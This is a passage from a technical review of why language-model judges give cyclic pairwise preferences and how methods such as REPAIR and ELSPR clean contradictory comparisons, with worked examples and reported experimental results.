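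Gupta and Kumar's data partly support the same explanation. Nearly all the summaries in their dataset are fluent, which should make fluency hard to judge. Llama's preferences formed cycles in 0.8% of triples when it judged coherence and 3.3% when it judged fluency. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 1.4% and 2.6%. But Qwen's rate was about the same on both, and Mistral's was lower on fluency.

Gupta and Kumar also argue that some documents are hard for every judge. In a separate test, judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, and Gupta and Kumar calculated a range around each score that should contain the human score at least 90% of the time. Different judges tended to have wide ranges on the same documents. But the formula uses the same margin for every score a judge gives on a criterion, so the width changes only when the range is cut off at an end of the scale. With a margin of two points, the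 range around a score of 3 covers all five values, while the range around a score of 5 covers three. Two judges can therefore have similar widths only because they gave similar scores.

Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people, too, violate transitivity mostly among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for noise in the answers.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of triples that form cycles stayed about the same as their lists grew. In a standard model of noisy comparisons, with items spaced evenly along a scale, that share falls towards zero, because mistakes happen mainly between neighbours and most triples in a long list contain items that are far apart. They conclude that language models' mistakes don't depend on distance in this way.

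Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because the constant share of cycles isn't evidence about what causes them. They made the shorter lists by drawing households at random from the full one, so every triple had the same chance of being included. The expected share of cycles is then the same at every length, even if all the mistakes are between similar households. The standard model predicts a fall because, in it, each new item extends the scale, whereas a larger sample from the same population mostly fills in the gaps.

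When two items are close in quality, something other than quality can decide the verdict. Similarity alone doesn't create a cycle, because a judge that could detect even the smallest difference would still rank near-equal items consistently.

### How position bias creates cycles

Position bias can make a judge's verdicts cyclic even when its underlying preferences are consistent. Suppose a judge correctly scores three summaries, A, B and C, at 1, 2 and 3 points, but adds 1.5 points to whichever it sees first in each comparison. If it sees A before B, B before C, and A before C, then A beats B by 2.5 to 2, B beats C by 3.5 to 3, and C beats A by 3 to 2.5.

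Asking in both orders removes this cycle but not every contradiction. The verdicts on A versus B and B versus C change with the order, so both count as ties, but C still beats A in both orders. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both count two ties and a win as a violation of transitivity.

Xu and colleagues compared averaging a judge's preferences over both orders with showing each pair once in a random order. For stronger judges, averaging worked better, reducing non-transitivity by 17% to 44%. They conclude that position bias contributes significantly to non-transitivity but is not its only cause, since violations remained among comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Gupta and Kumar don't describe swapping the order of their summaries, so position bias may account for some of the cycles they found.

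### Noise, changing criteria and training labels

Random variation in a judge's answers can also create cycles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then A beats C 98.8% of the time. A cycle appears if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or if all three verdicts are reversed. Each outcome has a probability of about 1%, so about 2% of such triples would be cycles even though the judge's preferences are transitive. The share of cycles rises to 7.5% if the first two probabilities are 80%, and to 15% if they are 70%. The rates of 1% to 6% in the 2026 studies therefore don't prove that the judges' preferences are intransitive.

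Repeating the questions helps separate noise from lasting contradictions, because noise averages out, but a few repetitions may not be enough. If a judge favours the better text only 55% of the time, the majority of three answers is still wrong 43% of the time. Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each question and still found many gaps too large for noise to explain, though the answers were dollar amounts rather than choices. Turning off the randomness in a judge's answers doesn't solve the problem either. The judge may then give the same wrong answer every time because of an irrelevant detail in the wording, and repetition can't reveal the mistake.

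Contradictions also become less common when verdicts on many questions are combined. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots with one another across AlpacaEval, the overall win rates contained no cycles. A few cycles appeared when the judge saw each pair of answers only once, in a random order. Even without cycles, the sizes of the win rates were not fully consistent with one another, and a ranking based on each chatbot's win rate against one fixed opponent changed with the choice of opponent.

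Xu and colleagues therefore propose comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Compared with using a fixed opponent, this raised the ranking's Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by human votes, from 82.1% to 86.3%. Much of the gain may come from the extra data, because each chatbot now faces 19 opponents instead of one. They also describe a tournament that places a new chatbot by matching it against opponents of similar strength. With 20 chatbots already ranked, it needs five matches instead of 20 and gives nearly the same results.

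A judge could also contradict itself by changing its criteria. Suppose one answer is the most accurate, another is the clearest and a third is the shortest:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge's preferences can form a cycle without any noise or position bias. If answer A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, a judge that prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that compares the first pair on accuracy, the second on clarity and the third on brevity will have the same cycle.

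None of the experiments above isolates this cause. Gupta and Kumar's prompts named a single criterion and the judges still produced cycles, so cycles can occur without several criteria in the question. But a word such as "coherence" can cover several qualities, and a judge may weigh them differently from one pair to the next. Giving the judge progressively narrower definitions would test this, by showing whether the cycles become rarer.

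The contradictions may also come from training, since a model could reproduce cycles in the preference labels it learned from. Measuring finished models can't establish this, because noise or position bias could produce the same cycles. Testing it requires training one copy of a model on consistent labels and another on contradictory labels, then comparing the results.

### Does reasoning help?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, lowered transitivity in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. A plausible reason is that the model writes a new argument for each pair. If it compares A and B on accuracy but B and C on style, the two verdicts are based on different standards, even if each argument is sensible.

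Pokharel and colleagues, by contrast, found while developing their prompts that asking for a brief justification along with the decision gave more consistent results than asking for the decision alone. With their final prompts, unlike with chain-of-thought, the model gives its decision before its justification. The justification could still affect the result, because it sometimes supported the opposite of the stated decision, and a second language model then extracted a final verdict from the whole output. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting the output, not from better reasoning.

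### What correlations across models can't show

Liu and colleagues compared ten models in 2024 and found that those with higher transitivity also tended to give more consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Models with higher commutativity tended to agree more with human labels. These correlations don't establish that training a model to be more consistent will also make it more reliable or more accurate.

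That doesn't follow, because a more capable model may do better on all of these measures without one improvement causing another. Noise also links the first two measures directly, since a judge whose answers vary at random will both disagree with itself and produce cycles. Ten models are also a small sample. With ten independent models, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95, and models from the same family are not independent.

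The relationship can also fail for particular models. On the list of homeless young people, Pokharel and colleagues measured a ζ of 0.92 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, yet τ, the agreement between two rankings by the same model, was almost identical at 0.923 and 0.925. But τ compares whole rankings, so this doesn't contradict the result for repeated questions.

Commutativity and human agreement are partly linked by arithmetic. If a judge's choice changes when two texts swap places, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the human label. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict on half of all pairs and matches the human label on 80% of those. Its agreement on the other half is 50%, so its overall agreement across both orders is 65%. If it kept its verdict on 90% of pairs and still matched the human label on 80% of those, overall agreement would rise to 77%.

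Training might raise commutativity without raising agreement with people. If the first judge learned to stick to an arbitrary choice on every pair where it used to change its mind, it would become fully consistent. It would be right on 80% of the pairs where it was already consistent and about 50% of the others, so its agreement with people would still be 65%.

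## How can contradictory comparisons be turned into consistent training data?

The simplest way to extend a set of preference labels is to chain them, so that "A beats B" and "B beats C" give "A beats C". This fails when the labels contain a cycle, because chaining then implies that every item in the cycle beats every other. In the earlier four-item example (A over B, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over A, D over C), chaining would turn the six labels into twelve, with two contradictory labels for each pair.

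Chaining works better when the labels are reliable. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) applied it to questions about causes and effects. If a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood weathers more, a program can add the question of whether a tsunami leads to more weathering. The paper also replaced words with their antonyms, such as "larger" with "smaller", and reversed the answers. Adding these examples reduced the share of answers that broke these rules from 12.0% to 6.0%. Adding examples that only paraphrased the questions with synonyms, without using the rules, left the share at 12.3%.

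Preference labels are too noisy to chain directly (inferring that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C), so newer methods resolve the contradictions first. Some generate new labels from a ranking, and others delete the labels that conflict with a ranking.

### REPAIR: writing new labels from a ranking

Liu and colleagues designed REPAIR for labels that are incomplete as well as contradictory. The name stands for Ranking Estimation and Preference Augmentation through Information Refinement. On the four-item example, it works like this:

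1. Calculate each item's win–loss rate, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. A and B have two wins and one loss each, so their rate is 1/3. C and D have one win and two losses, so theirs is −1/3.
2. Rank the items by this rate. A and B share first place, and C and D share last place.
3. Write a comparison for every pair that the ranking separates: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. Leave out the tied pairs.
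4. Add each comparison again with the two items in the other order. An extended version also adds the question "which is worse?", with the loser as the answer. The four comparisons become eight prompts, or sixteen with the reversed questions.

Three of the four comparisons were among the original labels. The fourth, A over C, reverses the original C over A. REPAIR also drops A over B and D over C, although neither pair has a label in the opposite direction. It drops both because of the single label C over A. If A had beaten C, the items A, B, D and C would have had three, two, one and no wins, and all six labels would have fitted that ranking. C's win instead leaves A and B tied on two wins, and D and C tied on one.

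If three items form a cycle and have no other comparisons, each has one win and one loss, so all three tie and REPAIR outputs no comparisons.

Liu and colleagues applied REPAIR to a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. The original labels contained almost no cycles, with a transitivity score of 98.4% on sets of five, so the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, which lowered the score to 87.6%. REPAIR then turned the 14,800 comparisons into 30,900 without contradictions, or 61,800 with the reversed questions. The 30,900 comparisons seem to include each pair in both orders, because Liu and colleagues report a commutativity score of 1 for the repaired data, which they couldn't calculate from one order. If so, the repaired data has about 15,450 distinct pairs, only 4% more than before, and most of the growth comes from swapping the items.

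### ELSPR: keeping the labels that fit

Yu and colleagues designed ELSPR to filter labels produced by a stronger model than the one being trained. They had Qwen2.5-Max, a large Alibaba model, compare 14 chatbots' answers to each question two at a time, in both orders. They then used ELSPR to remove some of its verdicts and trained smaller judges on the rest.

The program draws a preference graph, recording a tie when a verdict changes with the order of the items, and finds the groups of items whose preferences form cycles. Within each group, it removes the arrows and ranks the items by number of wins, treating equal numbers as a tie. It doesn't change the arrows between groups. The new graph has no cycles apart from ties, and the program keeps only the original labels that agree with it.

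All four items in the example belong to one group. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so ELSPR ties A with B and C with D, as REPAIR does. ELSPR keeps A over D, B over C and B over D. It deletes C over A, which contradicts the ranking, and A over B and D over C, because those pairs are now tied. ELSPR therefore keeps half the labels in this example, compared with about 80% in Yu and colleagues' data.

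The two methods always agree on the ranking when the judge has compared every pair and there are no ties. An item in a higher group beats everything in the lower groups, so it has more wins than any of those items. REPAIR writes out the whole ranking, while ELSPR keeps only the part already present in the judge's labels. In the earlier case of seven items, where the only fault is that the last item beats the first, REPAIR writes 19 comparisons and ELSPR keeps 18 of the 21 labels.

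A simple noise model shows each method's trade-offs. Suppose the four items have a true ranking, all 24 rankings are equally likely before we see any labels, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Weighting each ranking by how likely the six labels would be if it were true gives the probabilities below. The last column shows the result when a program deletes as few labels as possible.

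| Original label | Chance it is right | REPAIR | ELSPR | Fewest deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 90% | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| B over C | 90% | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| B over D | 90% | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| A over B | 78% | leaves out | deletes | keeps |
| D over C | 78% | leaves out | deletes | keeps |
| C over A | 22% | reverses | deletes | deletes |
| Number of labels | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
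| Expected share correct | 75% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

ELSPR produces the cleanest and smallest set. REPAIR leaves out two labels that each have a 78% chance of being right and adds one, A over C, with the same chance. Which set trains the better judge depends on whether the judge needs more examples or cleaner ones.

ELSPR counts a tie as a full win for both sides, so an item that tied with every other would have as many wins as one that beat them all. Counting a tie as half a win would avoid this.

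The cleaned data can also reward choosing by position. Suppose a judge compares A and B in both orders and picks whichever comes first each time, and the reconstructed graph puts A above B. Cleaning keeps the label from the prompt that showed A first, because it agrees with the graph, and removes the other. The remaining label is right, but the answer it marks as better is also the first option. If the judge favours the first position, the same is true of every pair that keeps only one of its two labels.

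### Ranking from a few comparisons

Liu and colleagues' data had only about six comparisons per source text, so the labels REPAIR produces can depend on the ranking method.

Turning many comparisons into one ranking is called rank aggregation. Besides the win–loss rate, Liu and colleagues consider the Bradley–Terry model and Elo, the rating system used in chess. In Elo, the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating.

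Suppose A has beaten B and C, and nobody has compared B with C. The win–loss rate ties B and C, which is sensible because the labels don't separate them, but Elo ranks one above the other. Suppose every item starts on 1,500 points and at most 32 can change hands per comparison. If A's win over B is processed first, B loses 16 points. A is then the favourite against C, so C loses only 15.3 points and finishes above B. If the results are processed in the opposite order, B finishes above C. REPAIR would then write a comparison between B and C that reflects only the order of the rows in a file.

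Liu and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry also gives B and C slightly different scores. The model's equations treat the two items alike, so the difference must come from how the software fits the scores. Counting nearly equal scores as ties would remove the difference.

Ranking by win–loss rate can lose valid labels when comparisons form a chain. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then B and C tie with one win and one loss each. REPAIR would correctly add A over C, A over D and B over D, but it would drop B over C, even though no other label contradicts it. Bradley–Terry ranks the items A, B, C, D. Elo usually gives the same order, but if B's win over C comes first and C's win over D comes last, C finishes about 1.5 points above B.

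The win–loss rate can even reverse a sound label. Suppose A and B both beat C, C beats D, and D beats both E and F. All five labels fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F. But C has one win and two losses, while D has two wins and one loss, so D gets the higher rate and REPAIR changes the label to prefer D over C. This happens because the rate ignores opponents' strength, and C lost to the two best items while D beat the two worst.

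Elo makes the same mistake after one pass through these results. Bradley–Terry can avoid it because it scores each item using its opponents' scores. It also needs some penalty on large scores, because when the labels contain no contradictions, moving the scores further apart always improves the fit slightly. But a heavy penalty brings the mistake back by pushing the scores towards a count of wins minus losses.

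Liu and colleagues chose the win–loss rate because it is simple, does not depend on the order of the rows and, in their view, works well with few comparisons. The chain and the six-item example suggest that a lightly penalised Bradley–Terry model is safer when there are few comparisons, although the judges Liu and colleagues trained on the three versions performed about equally well. When every pair has been compared once, the choice between the win–loss rate and Bradley–Terry hardly matters, because both rank items by their number of wins.

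ELSPR would keep every label in these examples, because none of them contains a cycle.

### Deleting fewer labels

Both REPAIR and ELSPR discard more labels than they need to. In the four-item example, deleting only the label C over A would remove every cycle. Finding the smallest set of labels to delete is slow for large graphs, so several methods use a shortcut that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It puts any unbeaten item in the first free place in a list and any item without a win in the last free place. If neither exists, it puts the item with the most wins minus losses in the first free place. It repeats this with the remaining items, then deletes the labels that contradict the finished list.

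In the four-item example, A and B have the same number of wins, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the program picks A, it deletes one label. If it picks B, the other three items form a cycle and it has to delete two. A program that deletes fewer labels than ELSPR therefore has to make choices that the number of wins doesn't determine.

Verdicts from several judges can help with those choices. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) weight each arrow by how strongly the judges, as a group, prefer one item to the other. The shortcut then tries to remove the cycles while deleting as little weight as possible, so it favours deleting an arrow backed by a narrow majority over one backed by every judge.

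Hu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true order if each judge gets each pair wrong independently and less than half the time. When the true order ranks every item, the probability of full recovery is at least

1 − 2P × e^(−Nε²/2)

where P is the number of pairs, N is the number of judges, and ε is one half minus the error rate. The guarantee is weak for small groups of judges. With ten items and a 10% error rate, it takes 94 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of recovery. Hu and colleagues used three small judges to choose among answers. The method may do much better than the guarantee, but the proof doesn't explain how well it works with three. Judges that share a bias, such as a taste for long answers, also break the assumption of independence.

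A model's own confidence is another source of evidence. *ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) has a chatbot compare its own answers and weights each arrow by the probability of the verdict. It starts with the most confident verdicts that connect all the answers, then marks less confident verdicts as contradictory if they would complete a cycle.

Suppose a model prefers A to B with 90% probability, B to C with 80%, and C to A with 55%. ContraSolver marks C over A, the least confident verdict in this cycle, as contradictory and trains the model on A over B and B over C. Counting wins would have tied the three answers, with one win each. ContraSolver trains only on verdicts that oppose a contradictory one, and leaves out verdicts that appear in no cycle. ELSPR does nearly the reverse, deleting labels only from cyclic groups. ContraSolver's approach works only if the confident verdicts are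 the accurate ones, which isn't the case if the confidence comes from position bias.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove cycles while a chatbot is learning. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a judge compares every pair, and the shortcut deletes verdicts to break any cycles. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. In the four-item example, deleting only C over A gives A, B, D and C rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If no verdicts were deleted, A and B would get the same reward, as would C and D.

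The experiments in *Voting with the Graph* also help compare deleting a conflicting verdict, as ELSPR does, with reversing it, as REPAIR sometimes does. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, chatbots scored 52.9% with the paper's deletion method, 51.0% with a simpler method that reversed conflicting verdicts, and 51.6% when the conflicts stayed in. Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of about one point. The paper takes this as evidence that discarding a doubtful verdict is safer than asserting its opposite. The result is only weak evidence against REPAIR, because the two methods tested may also have picked different verdicts to change, and REPAIR takes its reversals from a ranking of all the items.

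All of these methods can catch large mistakes between items far apart in the true ranking, but not the reversals of neighbours that noisy judges make most often, because those reversals create no cycles. In the noise model from *Voting with the Graph*, a wrong verdict between items d places apart creates on average about (d − 1)p² cycles of three with the items in between, where p is the chance that a verdict is right. If p is 0.9, that is about three cycles for items five places apart and none for neighbours.

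### Are some cycles real?

These methods assume that the contradictory comparisons come from a consistent underlying ranking. If some cycles reflect real preferences, a ranking misrepresents them, and a judge trained on that ranking learns the wrong preferences.

A person can make contradictory comparisons by following a stable rule. Liu and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which studied choices between gambles. Some people took the larger prize when the odds were nearly equal, but the better odds when the gap was wide. A reader might similarly prefer the more detailed of two answers unless it is much longer. Given answers of 100, 150 and 200 words, each more detailed than the last, they would choose 150 words over 100 and 200 over 150, but 100 over 200. They would repeat this cycle every time they compared the three answers.

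Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), disputed much of the evidence for such cycles. They argued that people's choices often fit rankings that are consistent at any one moment but change over time. If someone ranks three answers by accuracy today and by brevity tomorrow, combining their choices from both days can produce a cycle that neither ranking contains.

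Cycles can also arise when every annotator is consistent, because preference datasets often record the majority verdict on each pair. If the three criteria in the earlier table (accuracy, clarity and brevity) were three annotators instead, their majority verdicts would form the same cycle. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a benchmark that rates language models on several measures. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. If the model that does better on most measures wins each comparison, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

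That count shows that such cycles exist, but not that they are common. With three voters who rank at random, one in 18 sets of three items forms a majority cycle. The benchmark's 23 models form 1,771 sets of three, so random rankings would produce about 98 cycles per subject for each choice of three measures. Speed and accuracy also conflict more obviously than the tastes of people who rate summaries.

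Majority verdicts can't form a cycle if the voters' rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the items can be placed along one line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes items less the further they lie from it in either direction. Annotators who disagree only about the ideal length of a summary would have single-peaked rankings. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found that 1,426, or 41%, were single-peaked in every subject. The same test would work on preference data in which each annotator has ranked the same texts.

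When a majority cycle reflects annotators' actual preferences, repairing it removes information. REPAIR and ELSPR would leave no labels for the three annotators above, although each majority verdict matches what two of them prefer. Any ranking of the three answers would contradict at least one of those verdicts.

A ranking based on wins can also change when an unrelated item is added or removed. In the four-item example, REPAIR ties A with B. Without C in the dataset, A would beat both B and D, B would beat D, and REPAIR would keep A over B. Gordienko and colleagues found a similar effect when they ranked models by their average place across measures. Adding a version of Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus, and additions caused similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

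One alternative is to use a preference model that allows cycles. Bradley–Terry can't represent one, because it gives each item a single score and single scores always form a ranking. If its training labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, the best it can do is give all three the same score. A model with two numbers for each item, x and y, has more freedom. It can set the probability that item i beats item j to

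1/(1 + e^−(x_i y_j − y_i x_j))

If a model places answers A, B and C evenly around a circle of radius one, each beats the next with a probability of 70%. The model can fit a real cycle, but it can also fit noise. It also doesn't determine which of the three answers is best. A chatbot trained on it could give each answer a third of the time, as a good player does in rock, paper, scissors, but a search engine has to put one document first.

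### Telling noise from real preferences

A ranking can be the better training target even if a few cycles reflect real preferences, as long as most conflicts are noise. Suppose three items have a true ranking and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. When the labels form a cycle, 37% of them are wrong on average, almost four times the usual rate. Deleting cyclic labels also removes many correct ones, but the labels that remain are more accurate.

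Some evidence suggests that noise is common. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, Hu and colleagues found cycles on 64% of programming tasks and 38% of maths problems. Answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so conflicting tastes are a less likely cause of cycles than they are with essays. Several of the ten answers may also have been equally correct, which would make many comparisons close. With the three small judges, removing the cycles improved answers by 0.7 to 1.5 points on all five benchmarks, though Hu and colleagues don't give margins of error.

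The wording of the prompt also affects how often cycles appear. In *Voting with the Graph*, a prompt that led the judge to declare more ties produced cycles in 2.3% of sets of four answers, compared with 6.7% for the most decisive prompt. This fits the idea that many cycles come from forcing a choice between similar answers. But more ties also mean fewer arrows, which makes cycles rarer whatever their cause.

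The experiments on REPAIR can't settle the question. Liu and colleagues created most of the contradictions by flipping labels at random, so nearly all the conflicts in their data were noise. The proofs behind the newer methods have the same limitation, because they assume a true order without cycles. ELSPR was tested on contradictions that a real judge had produced, which is a fairer test, though the cause of those contradictions is unknown.

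Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking about the same three pairs many times, varying the order and wording, and recording how often A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of these, so if every answer comes from some ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Three probabilities of 0.8 add up to 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce. About a dozen answers per pair would put that total two standard errors above the limit.

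A total of 2 or less has more than one possible explanation. If the majority verdicts become transitive as more answers are collected, noise around one ranking is a good explanation. If they still form a cycle, the judge may be switching between rankings, or the labels may come from annotators with different tastes. Fitting one ranking would then hide a real disagreement, so it would be better to train on each annotator's labels separately or to state the criterion in the prompt.

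The most direct test would be to show the pairs whose labels a method would change to new annotators, before training and without revealing the earlier verdicts. In the four-item example, researchers would ask about A and C. If most of the new annotators chose A, reversing the label was right, but if most chose C, the method had removed a real preference to make the data look consistent. For REPAIR, Liu and colleagues could run a simpler check without annotators. They know which labels they flipped, so they could count how many the method restored.

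## Does training on repaired comparisons make judgements more transitive?

In both the REPAIR and ELSPR experiments, judges trained on repaired comparisons produced fewer cycles than judges trained on the original comparisons. But training on the original comparisons had already helped a great deal, and accounted for about three quarters of the total gain in the REPAIR experiment. Neither method changed agreement with human labels by much more than one percentage point.

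### The REPAIR experiment

Liu and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on Summarize from Feedback, a dataset in which people chose the better of two summaries. They trained one copy on the 14,800 perturbed comparisons, with 10% of the labels flipped, a second on the 30,900 repaired ones, and a third on the repaired data plus reversed questions. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They then tested all three copies and the untuned model on the same 200 source texts.

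The untuned model's verdicts were free of cycles in 81.1% of sets of five summaries and matched the human labels 64.3% of the time. Training on the perturbed data raised these figures to 91.9% and 70.3%. Training on the repaired data raised transitivity further, to 95.4%, while agreement with the human labels stayed almost the same at 70.1%. Training on the perturbed data therefore accounted for 10.8 points of the 14.3-point gain in transitivity, and the repair accounted for the other 3.5. The copy also trained on reversed questions scored 95.2% on transitivity and 69.7% on agreement with the human labels.

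The benefit of repair looks larger if we count failures. The share of sets with a cycle fell from 18.9% to 8.1% with ordinary training and to 4.6% with repaired data, so training on repaired data left 43% fewer failures than ordinary training.

Suppose a judge's verdicts follow one ranking, except that it reverses a few at random. The three scores then correspond to reversing 3.5%, 1.4% and 0.8% of verdicts, so the repair would have corrected about six verdicts in a thousand. The true reversal rates are probably higher, because judges mostly reverse close pairs and those reversals rarely create cycles. Even so, the judge trained on perturbed data disagreed with people on about 30% of comparisons. Most of those disagreements were unrelated to cycles, which may be why removing cycles improved agreement with people so little.

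### Why flipped labels did so little harm

The judge trained on perturbed data was much more consistent than the labels in that data. It had to compare every pair of summaries, and 91.9% of its sets were free of cycles. The perturbed data reached 87.6% only because most pairs had no label. If every pair among five summaries had a label and 10% of the labels were flipped at random, only 55% of the sets would be free of cycles.

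Random flips are unrelated to the summaries' content, so a judge can't learn a rule from them that applies to new texts. It mainly learns what the other 90% of the labels have in common. Fine-tuning also shows the judge which differences annotators care about. It made the verdicts depend less on the order of the summaries, which also reduces cycles. Liu and colleagues don't measure how much each effect contributed.

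Ordinary training can therefore overcome random flips fairly easily, but contradictions that follow a pattern may be harder. If a stronger model prefers detailed answers in some comparisons and short ones in others, a judge trained on its verdicts could learn both preferences, along with the cycles they cause.

### Does the gain hold up in other runs?

The REPAIR results have no margins of error, but a second run on the same dataset gives some idea of the uncertainty. The untuned Llama model scored 81.1% on transitivity in the first run and 84.7% in the second, although Liu and colleagues describe the setup as the same. This 3.6-point difference is slightly larger than the gain from the repair in the first run. Comparisons within a run are more reliable because all the judges evaluated the same texts, and in the second run the repaired data again gave the better result, by 5.1 points.

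A third run replaced the summaries with search results from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. For each of 1,000 queries, a keyword search had found ten passages and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, had ranked them. The judges were trained on 800 of the queries and tested on the other 200. On this dataset, the score that the paper calls human agreement measures agreement with GPT-3.5-turbo.

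| Run | Score | Untuned | Perturbed data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, first run | s_tran(5) | 81.1% | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| | Agreement with people | 64.3% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Summaries, second run | s_tran(5) | 84.7% | 92.4% | 97.5% |
| | Agreement with people | 62.9% | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Search passages | s_tran(5) | 74.2% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| | Agreement with GPT-3.5-turbo | 57.2% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

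Training on the repaired data gave transitivity scores 3.5 to 5.1 points higher in all three runs, so the effect is probably real. Ordinary training contributed more than the repair in each run. The search passages were also a favourable test for REPAIR, because their noisy labels were derived from a single ranking written by GPT-3.5-turbo.

The second summary run also compared three ways of estimating the ranking. On this dataset, the choice of method mattered less than using one at all. The table gives results for the win–loss rate. Transitivity was 97.7% and human agreement 71.4% with Elo, compared with 98.6% and 71.2% with the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry's transitivity was only 1.1 points higher than the win–loss rate's, a gap far smaller than the untuned model's change between runs. Elo did as well as the win–loss rate even though its rankings depend on the order of the rows.

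### Filtering a stronger model's verdicts

The contradictions in the ELSPR experiment came from a real judge, Qwen2.5-Max, so they are more likely to follow a pattern. Yu and colleagues trained their judges on 14 chatbots' answers to the AlpacaEval questions and tested them on answers from seven other chatbots.

AlpacaEval has five sets of questions. For each set, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all of Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts and another on the verdicts that ELSPR kept. They then tested each of the ten judges on all five sets and recorded the share of answers that belonged to cyclic groups.

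| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 81.5% | 70.3% |
| Trained on all verdicts | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Trained on filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 48.1% |

For Qwen, ordinary training lowered the share by 17.2 points, and filtering lowered it by another 13.8, from 64.28% to 50.50%. Deleting a random 20% of the verdicts had no such effect. Filtering also lowered structural entropy from 0.81 to 0.72, which means the judges separated the answers more clearly. Repeating the experiment with Llama as the base model gave similar results.

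For both base models, the filtered judge had a lower share than its unfiltered counterpart in all 25 combinations of five training sets and five test sets. The Qwen judges improved about as much on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, by an average of 13.2 points on the questions they had trained on, with new answers, and 13.9 points on the other four sets.

Judges trained on all the verdicts ended up about as inconsistent as their teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, which had a share of 68.0%, while judges trained on the filtered verdicts were more consistent than the teacher. This fits the idea that a judge can pick up contradictions from its teacher. It could also explain why the repair accounted for more of the total gain here (44% for Qwen and 56% for Llama) than in the REPAIR experiment, though the two experiments used different measures, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

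The share of answers in cyclic groups overstates how often a judge contradicts itself, as the earlier seven-item example showed. If a judge flipped a coin for each of the 21 pairs among seven answers, the average share would be 96%. If it flipped again after the answers were swapped, the share would be close to 100%, because every changed verdict would count as a tie. A share of 50.5% is therefore well below chance, but it doesn't mean that half the verdicts are wrong.

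Those ties also make it unclear whether the judges trained on filtered data formed fewer real cycles or only changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places. ELSPR's filter targets both problems, because it also deletes many of the verdicts that changed with the order. Yu and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement remains among pairs that got the same verdict in both orders.

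The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that let the judge declare a tie, filtering lowered the average share by only 3.4 points, from 78.5% to 75.1%. With the original prompt, and each judge tested on its own set of questions, the share fell by 13.2 points. When ties were allowed, the share rose on Vicuna, one of the five sets, from 83.2% to 85.9%. Yu and colleagues attribute this rise to the measure, which leaves out groups in which every answer ties with every other. The unfiltered judge declared ties in 10.1% of Vicuna comparisons, and the filtered judge in 6.1%.

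Filtering raised agreement with people from 66.5% to 67.1%, equivalent to about four of the test's roughly 650 questions. Agreement rose by at most 1.2 points in four of the five pairs of judges and did not change in the fifth. There was little room for a larger gain, because Qwen2.5-Max agreed with people 68.9% of the time and the researchers cite a rate of only 65.7% between human annotators. The judges' rankings of chatbots were already close to the human ones, with an average correlation of 0.96 before filtering and 0.97 after.

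### What is transitivity worth when sorting?

Greater transitivity should matter most for a program that relies on it. Liu and colleagues tested this with PairS (Pairwise-Preference Search), which they had introduced in *Aligning with Human Judgement*. PairS sorts texts by merge sort, with a language model making the comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared the sorted list with the reference ranking using Spearman's correlation, which on their scale is 100 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

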